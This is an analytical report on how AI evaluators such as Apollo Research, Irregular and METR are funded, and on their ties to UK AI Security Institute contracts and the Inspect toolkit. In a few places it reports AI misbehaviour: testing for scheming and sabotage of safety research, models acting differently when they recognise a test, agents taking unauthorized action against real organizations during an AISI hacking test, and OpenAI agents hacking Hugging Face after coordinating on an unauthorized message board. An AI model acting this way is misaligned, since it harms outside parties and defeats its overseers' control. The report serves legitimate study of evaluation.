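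Apollo's link to the £545,000 contract is much more doubtful. The contract was for capture-the-flag tasks, and DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) names a subcontractor, Crystal Peak, but not Apollo. The department redacted the names of the key staff. Both sides signed on 12 December 2024. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), published the next day, described its evaluation work at some length but didn't mention hacking tests. Apollo was testing models for scheming, or covertly pursuing their own goals, and planned to test whether they could sabotage AI research. It reported that it had expanded its partnership with the UK institute, but it planned to leave Rethink Priorities within a few months, while the contract would still be running.

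The AI Security Institute's £5 million contract, awarded in July 2025, covered both hacking and autonomy. Whoever had built the hacking tasks would have been well placed to win it, so the two contracts may well have gone to the same team. But autonomy is closer to Apollo's interests, and the timing doesn't rule Apollo out, since Apollo Research (2026) still described its departure from the sponsor as under way in January 2026. These two contracts were probably not Apollo's, but the public documents are not conclusive.

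The answer makes an enormous difference to Apollo's finances. The amounts below assume $1.27 to the pound.

| Contracts that were Apollo's | Value | Compared with Open Philanthropy's two grants |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tasks only | $0.3 million | 8% |
| Evaluation tasks and hacking tasks | $1.0 million | 27% |
| All three, with the last at its first estimate of £2.5 million | $4.2 million | 112% |
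| All three at full value | $7.3 million | 198% |

The British government was a minor source of income for Apollo if only the first contract was Apollo's, but became its largest known source if all three were. At $200,000 per person, the £5 million alone would pay for about 32 people for a year, more than Apollo employed at the end of 2024. But that money would have arrived two years after Apollo opened, so it could explain Apollo's growth but not its founding.

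If all of its contracts went through its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, governments and developers together accounted for at most $960,504 of Apollo's recorded revenue in 2024. The sponsor's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) divides $1,909,530 of revenue from research contracts among its programs, and no program had more than $960,504. Apollo belonged to a program that supported ten projects in 2024, including Epoch.

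Apollo had 15 staff in the spring of 2024 and hired five more by December. At $200,000 each, a team of 15 to 20 would cost $3–4 million a year. Contracts with all customers could therefore have covered at most about a third of Apollo's costs, and the British contract for evaluation tasks would have covered 7–10%. This limit is approximate because Rethink Priorities records revenue when it completes the work rather than when the customer pays. At the end of the year, it held a further $176,196 in advance payments for unfinished work across the whole charity.

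### Growth and survival

The 8% figure may understate how much the contract mattered at the time, because it compares payment for twelve weeks with grants that Apollo could spend over several years. At Apollo's usual cost per person, fifteen people would cost about $690,000 for twelve weeks. The contract was worth about $295,000, over 40% of that, and Apollo was in the middle of doubling its staff.

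The same sum would pay for one or two researchers for a year. Rethink Priorities would probably have kept some of it. Its fees for new projects now start at 14%, or about £33,000 on this contract, though Apollo may have had different terms.

Contract money is less useful than a grant of the same size, because staff have to do the work the customer ordered. The difference may have been small for Apollo, because the institute wanted tests for deception, which Apollo had been founded to build. Apollo said that a lack of money had made it slow to offer people jobs, and that some candidates had gone to industry instead. Government money that arrived during a round of hiring could well have let Apollo hire candidates it would otherwise have lost.

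The contract mattered less to Apollo's survival. At the end of 2024, the charity Rethink Priorities held $1,938,314 that donors had reserved for Apollo (*Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report*, 2025). At a cost of $3–4 million a year, this would last six to eight months. Apollo tried to keep at least six months of funding in hand and said it had averaged nine. Without the January contract, its reserves would have lasted about a month less.

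Apollo's leaders had a funding problem that government could in principle have solved. In December 2024 they were still spending a lot of time on fundraising and wanted donors who would commit to recurring gifts of at least a million dollars. A government can make such a commitment more easily than most foundations, but the British contracts offered nothing close to it.

The hacking contract shows how unreliable this income could be. Bids were due by 22 August 2024, according to DSIT (2025), and the parties signed almost four months later. Because of the delay, and because officials had not yet confirmed the next year's budget, the department added a clause that let either side end the work on 31 March 2025 with a month's notice. An evaluator with three months of money left could have closed before the signing. The contract seems to have survived the budget review, as the department later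 gave its end date as September 2025.

Rethink Priorities may not have counted on all of the money from the hacking contract. The contract was worth about $692,000, but at the end of 2024 the charity expected about $445,000 in 2025 from all the customer contracts it had signed. The accounts contain no explanation for the gap, but the charity may have left out the part of the contract that the department could still cancel.

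### Irregular's first customer and its later ones

Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, grew much faster than Apollo, mainly with private money. Its British contract of early 2024 eventually came to £293,151. PublicTechnology valued a second contract, which began that September, at almost £460,000. Together they were worth a little under $1 million.

A year later Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million from Sequoia Capital, Redpoint Ventures and others, more than 80 times the value of the two contracts. Investment isn't income, so annual revenue is a better comparison. The company would say only that its annual revenue had reached "millions". The second contract, worth about $580,000, would equal 29% of annual revenue if that was $2 million, or about 12% if it was $5 million.

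The first contract may have mattered more to Irregular. If the November 2023 founding date is right, the company was only a few months old in the spring of 2024 and would have had few other customers, so the British government's $370,000 for twelve weeks' work could easily have been most of its income. By the autumn of 2025, the government might have been only a minor customer.

Irregular most wanted people to notice its developer customers. Its press release named OpenAI and Anthropic in the opening lines and the UK government much further down. Irregular pointed out that OpenAI had cited its evaluations in the published safety reports for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. It also explained in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that working with developers gives it an early view of how models are changing. A government customer could offer that benefit only if it had early access itself and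 was free to share what it learned. By 2026 OpenAI was calling Irregular one of its outside partners for cybersecurity testing.

The small British contracts may still have helped Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, win its large private customers. The company was in "stealth mode" in late 2024, keeping its business largely out of sight, so a government contract was one of the few things an outsider could check. Developers may also have learned about its work directly. They were letting the UK institute test their models, and the institute was using tests that Pattern Labs had helped build. A developer that found the results useful might have asked who had made the tests.

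The public record is consistent with this, since the first British contract came in February 2024 and the OpenAI reports that Irregular cites came out in 2025. But developers often pay for private work long before they credit anyone in public. The institute may also have hired Pattern Labs for the same reasons that developers did. The company had staff with national security experience and had written a paper with RAND on preventing the theft of AI models. If those qualifications attracted both the institute and the developers, the developers would probably have hired the company without the British contract.

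It is also unclear how much Apollo's contract with the UK institute helped it win other work. By the end of 2024, after that contract, Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 before release, expanded its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and begun partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. But OpenAI had already used Apollo to test its fine-tuning service by May of that year. Apollo's best publicity was probably its demonstration of GPT-4 trading on inside information. The BBC and Bloomberg covered it, and the head of the American securities regulator mentioned it in a speech. The British government gave Apollo an audience for the demonstration at the AI Safety Summit, which may have helped its reputation more than the contract did, since few people outside the institute would have known that Apollo held the contract.

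A statement from a developer or investor that the institute's judgment had influenced a decision to pay would be better evidence, but neither Irregular's announcement nor Apollo's updates contain one. Having the government as a reference may have helped Irregular, because the company was new and secretive when the government hired it, but this seems unlikely to have been the main reason for $80 million of investment.

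### Donors and developers as rival sources

METR is the clearest case of an evaluator that grew without selling its best-known work. Its policy is to take no payment for the evaluations it lists publicly. This protects its independence from the companies it tests, but METR has to fund salaries from other sources, such as donations.

Rethink Priorities relied mainly on contributions, which is more typical of a charity. In 2024 it received $18.0 million in contributions and $1.9 million in contract fees, including money for the projects it sponsored. The British contract for evaluation tasks was worth about 15% of those fees and 1.4% of the charity's total revenue. The charity said its contract revenue came mainly from research services for other non-profits, so philanthropic money may have funded those fees too.

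| Organization | Known government money | Other known money |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Probably $0.3 million in 2024; up to $7.3 million if all three contracts were its own | About $4.7 million in donations, developers' contracts and later investment |
| Irregular | Just under $1 million from two British contracts | $80 million in investment, and developers' share of annual revenue in the "millions" |
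| METR | No payment for the evaluations it lists | Donations; no payment from developers for those evaluations |
| Rethink Priorities, including the projects it sponsored, in 2024 | Probably about $0.3 million | $18.0 million in donations and about $1.6 million in other contract fees |

Apollo's contract appears twice in the table, once as its own income and once as its sponsor's. None of the other government sums is complete, because an evaluator can receive public money as a subcontractor or through an intermediary. For example, the UK institute's £2.3 million evaluation fund had unnamed recipients, which could have included any of these organizations.

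Foundations also paid for tests that governments then used. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* puts the foundation's spending on better benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these benchmarks. The program cost about twice as much as all the tests and closely related research that the UK institute is known to have bought by the end of 2025. A government that can use a foundation's benchmarks has less need to buy its own, so official interest in evaluations could grow without bringing evaluators much government income.

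Developers funded the field through grants as well as contracts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, runs an AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo, FAR.AI, SecureBio, Faculty, FutureHouse and Nemesys Insights among the recipients. All six have also worked on government evaluation contracts, if the first British contract to Rethink Priorities was Apollo's. Any of them could therefore have grown because of government money, developers' money or both.

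This overlap weakens the case that government contracts were necessary. If a developer, a foundation and a government all want tests for the same risk, an evaluator that loses one funder can often turn to another. It would depend more on government for tests that use secret information, which a foundation can't supply and a developer may not have.

### Whose "market demand"?

In January 2026, Apollo Research decided to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. It cited "a quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations, and thought a non-profit would struggle to meet that demand on a large scale. The buyers it described were mostly private. It planned to keep evaluating models with frontier developers and to sell safety tools to companies that build or use advanced AI agents. It didn't mention government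 contracts as a reason for the change.

In the summer of 2023, Apollo already planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year. The demand of 2026 therefore helps to explain only the timing of the change. In late 2024, an Apollo foundation obtained non-profit status in the United States, an odd step for an organization that expected customers to cover its costs soon.

More investors were interested in the new company than it could accept. The venture firm 50Y led the round, but Apollo didn't publish the amount. The change revived the founders' old worry about the incentives of selling audits for profit. Apollo responded by reserving board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. The first of these directors was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had advised Apollo since 2024.

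Apollo said that philanthropy would continue to support its governance work and some of its research. So the market that led Apollo to become a company didn't fully pay for its work advising governments, even though governments were among those who benefited.

Some of the developers' demand may have come indirectly from governments. Since August 2025, a developer that hires Apollo may be doing so partly to follow the EU's Code of Practice, and its payment would look like any other private income in Apollo's accounts. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all working with Apollo by the end of 2024, when the Code was still in its early drafts, so the Code could have increased their demand later but didn't create it. They already had reasons to want Apollo's tests, including their own safety policies and the risk of embarrassment if a released model turned out to deceive its users.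 The Code also has no obvious connection to the sale of monitoring tools to companies that merely use AI agents.

Apollo's latest work for OpenAI is a better guide to the size of this market than its announcement was. A November 2026 post, listed beside Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), describes a four-month pilot with six evaluators, covering OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use of its models. At Apollo's 2023 figure of $200,000 per person a year, the staff time would cost $400,000, about a third more than the whole British contract for evaluation tasks. The true cost is probably higher, since salaries in the field have risen. Neither company has said how much of the cost OpenAI is paying.

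## Whether the institutes' own testing replaced outside evaluators or helped them

In May 2024 Apollo Research had 15 staff. The UK institute, which had recently become one of its customers, had more than 30 technical researchers and was still hiring. Government interest in evaluation could therefore have hurt outside evaluators as well as helped them, because a government with its own testing team may need them less and may compete with them for staff.

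### The team Britain built

Hogarth started with one AI researcher in the science department and wanted to build a "startup inside the government". By February 2024 he was aiming for 50–60 technical researchers by the end of the year. In May the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted more than 30 and called the group one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff.

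By late 2025 AISI had studied over 30 frontier systems. It based its published findings mainly on its own evaluations, which included automatically graded questions, simulated computer networks for models to attack, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested.

The UK institute's budget is roughly £60 million a year, about eight times the US institute's $10 million. Its known contracts for tests and closely related research came to £8.9–11.4 million over about two and a half years, or around £4 million a year. Outside testing therefore probably took less than a tenth of its budget, though the budget may have been smaller at first. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than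 ten times the total value of those contracts.

### What the institute could have taken from evaluators

A developer has less reason to hire an evaluator if a government will test its model for free and the developer can cite the result. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their results in November and December 2024. But Apollo also tested o1 before release, so the institutes' testing didn't stop OpenAI from using an outside evaluator.

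The institute has since moved into Apollo's specialty. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, would sabotage safety research while playing research assistants at an AI company, and whether they could tell a test from real use. Free government testing would be most likely to displace outsiders in this area, yet Apollo's November 2026 pilot with OpenAI covers similar questions. OpenAI might have hired Apollo sooner, or for more work, if the institute had stayed out of the field, but there is no sign of that.

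The institute also had little outside testing to displace in its first year. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that developers were unlikely to accept meaningful outside tests unless regulation made them. It quoted METR describing its earlier work with developers as "informal". METR didn't charge for its evaluations, so a free government test could not undercut it. A company like Irregular, which sells its work, had more to lose, but it won OpenAI and Anthropic as customers while the institute was testing their models.

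Competition for staff is a more serious worry. Apollo opened with eight people, and the institute's technical staff would be enough for a dozen organizations of that size. The institute planned an office in San Francisco partly to recruit American talent, which put it in competition with evaluators there too. But most of its staff would presumably have stayed in companies or universities otherwise, rather than founding evaluators. The leaders Hogarth named in early 2024 fit that guess. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, Jade Leung from OpenAI and Chris Summerfield from Oxford.

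The institute took some people from evaluators and similar groups. The Taskforce's secondees and recruits from safety groups were early examples, and the institute says its technical staff include people from non-profit labs. The public record doesn't show how many came directly from a third-party evaluator, or whether any had been about to start one. Apollo said it had lost candidates to industry but didn't mention losing any to government.

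People also moved from the institute to outside groups. Jay Bailey spent 20 months there as a research engineer, then became technical lead for a set of tests maintained by Arcadia Impact, an outside group. Staff like him bring experience that such a group would struggle to provide itself, such as testing unreleased models. A government team can therefore reduce the supply of founders for a couple of years and increase it later.

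Classified knowledge gives the institute an advantage that no founder can match. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and GCHQ's director sat on the institute's advisory board. Narayan (2026) confirmed in a ministerial answer in Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute works with the national security community. The institute also keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't reuse or check them.

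This advantage matters most for weapons and hacking, and much less for deception and autonomy, where Apollo and METR started. Even for weapons and hacking, the institute still bought tests from outsiders. Secrecy seems to have limited what evaluators could learn and publish more than whether they got work. The institute also borrowed METR's method to measure the length of hacking tasks that models could complete.

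### Inspect

The AI Security Institute's biggest contribution to outside evaluators may be Inspect, a free software toolkit for writing and running evaluations, which it released in May 2024. Its documentation divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

For a capture-the-flag task, the dataset contains the instructions and the correct flag. The solver sends the instructions to the model and lets it type commands inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the model's code can't damage anything else. The scorer checks whether the model's answer matches the flag. Inspect also logs each run, so the tester can see where an attempt failed. A tester who has an account with another company can try the same task on that company's model by changing only the model's name in the command.

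A companion collection, Inspect Evals, now offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The playbook, from June 2026, adds advice on the infrastructure around the tests, such as how to run untrusted code and control the cost of model use. The institute wanted other evaluators to be able to start without developing all of this themselves.

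Established evaluators gave up their own software for Inspect. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect* (November 2024), Apollo Research said that, after a three-month trial, it was abandoning a framework it had built over the previous year. Apollo expected to get features that "would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes. It knew it would lose some control over the design, might wait longer for features, and could spend weeks converting old tests. METR also moved its evaluations from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, and recommended that new projects use Inspect.

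Inspect could help a founder by reducing the costs in the entry condition. The hypothetical evaluator with £1.45 million in grants is £50,000 short, which would pay for about four months of an engineer's time at Apollo's 2023 figure of $200,000 per person a year. If Inspect saved that much time, the founder could start without a contract. But Inspect was released about a year after Apollo opened and two years after METR's work began, so it couldn't have drawn either of them into the work.

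Free software also doesn't make dangerous tests safe to run. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during one of its routine hacking tests. The institute lost control of the test despite having over 100 technical staff, so a new evaluator with a handful of engineers would have good reason to worry about running one.

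### Shared standards, and work left to others

Before Inspect offered a common format, Apollo found it "quite painful" to convert its tests into each partner's format. A common format lets an evaluator write a test once and give it to a government, a developer and other researchers. It may also make evaluators easier to replace, because a customer can have one firm maintain tests that another wrote.

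The institute has also influenced standards of evidence. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that the institute had criticized many tests for scheming because they relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. This criticism was useful to Apollo, but it came from a customer that was becoming a rival. Better standards help careful evaluators distinguish themselves from careless ones, but they also make a convincing test more expensive.

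Inspect, a government project, very probably led to a new outside organization, Meridian Labs. Allaire (2024), who led Inspect's development at the institute and is now a founder of Meridian, described it in *Case Study* as a way to encourage collaboration on safety testing, particularly in the public sector. Meridian makes tools for evaluators to analyze Inspect's results and run coding agents in it, but its known products don't include assessments of models.

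Arcadia Impact shows how precarious such work can be. Its engineering taskforce launched Inspect Evals with the UK institute and Canada's Vector Institute in November 2024, and the UK institute has paid the taskforce to run the collection since January 2025. By September the taskforce had delivered about £110,000 of work, and it asked to expand from 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff to 3. The UK institute instead offered £53,000 for the next three months, enough for 1.2, because of a tight budget and a new requirement to include value-added tax.

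Arcadia asked donors for $50,000 to make up the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, gave $10,000 from charitable funds he could allocate, and wrote that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions. Staff at both the British and American institutes used the collection, and some relied on it to check their systems before testing exercises. Donors were therefore subsidizing a tool that two governments used, and its maintainers couldn't count on either government for enough money to answer bug reports promptly.

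### Did outside testing spare governments the expense?

Britain paid to build its own testing operation even though it hired at least half a dozen outside suppliers in the operation's first year. In 2025, after Britain had set this up, Scale AI claimed that outside testing would spare governments the cost of running their own.

An in-house operation is expensive, as Scale said, but Britain's wasn't particularly slow. The British institute began testing models before release within about eight months of Hogarth's arrival, while Scale and the US institute took 20 months to publish their first joint test, DualChem. These times give little support to the idea that private testing is quicker, though the comparison is uneven because a government can run existing tests on a model long before it has written a good new one.

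It is harder to judge whether an in-house team can keep up. Testing thirty systems in two years, or about 15 a year, might cover the main releases from a few leading developers, but it wouldn't cover hundreds of models if the EU's threshold ever brought that many under the Act. Once Britain had paid for Inspect, other governments didn't have to build the same thing. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals. British public spending probably saved the American government more work than Scale's unpaid partnership had by then.

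### Building tests and judging models

Most of the institute's outside evaluation contracts were for parts of the testing process. For example, Deloitte wrote chemistry questions and graded answers, and Rethink Priorities supplied hacking tasks. The institute could then decide which models to test and what the results meant. Such suppliers learn to build good tests, but they are closer to subcontractors than to independent evaluators because they don't necessarily get access to unreleased models and have no verdicts of their own to publish.

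A few contractors did work closer to judging safety. Trail of Bits evaluated guardrails, and Faculty surveyed how attackers might get past models' defenses. Neither award notice mentions a right to publish independent conclusions, although a notice wouldn't necessarily include one. The institute had promised not to declare any system safe, so it left others to judge developers' overall safety claims, but it didn't pay outsiders to do so.

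Building tests under contract may still help a supplier become an evaluator, but the supplier also needs other customers. Irregular began with British contracts, and in 2026 the institute published research "alongside" it showing that evaluators can underestimate recent models' hacking abilities if they limit how much text the models may process. By then Irregular had also worked directly with developers, which gave it access to models and a public record that a test contract could not.

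AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, gives a demanding definition of independence. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and funding that continues after an unflattering result, and they want those placed inside a developer to have no other significant business with it. The last condition would be awkward for several established evaluators, such as Apollo, which plans to sell monitoring tools to companies that build AI agents. A government could provide the secure funding the signatories want, but only if it didn't control the judgments it paid for.

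METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, the government team had full access to the reasoning of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's. So government backing didn't guarantee better access than a non-profit could negotiate.

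### What Apollo still wanted in 2026

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. The risk also depends on how well the developer monitors the model and responds to warning signs, which nobody can learn from the model alone. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test than it would in real use.

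Apollo's example was an incident at OpenAI that summer, in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the incident, as they recount in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Apollo thought testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

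A contract to build tests for the UK institute could hardly have met this need. Apollo could write a better test for deception and the institute could run it on a finished model, but the results would not show whether training had rewarded the model for deceiving people. The institute could not force developers to open their training records, so it had no such access to give a contractor.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's new work with OpenAI. Apollo's staff plan to examine whether training gives models a reason to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, which matters because readers of a favorable report need to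 know what the evaluators weren't allowed to see.

OpenAI still limits the access, and Mowshowitz observed that nobody had forced the company to grant it. Apollo argued that outside evaluators can spread the cost of specialist research across several developers, but only if such assessments become normal practice rather than a favor from one cooperative company. A government could make them normal by requiring them, but the UK institute can't require them, and the European Commission's independence rule might bar an evaluator that has worked inside OpenAI from testing models for the Commission.
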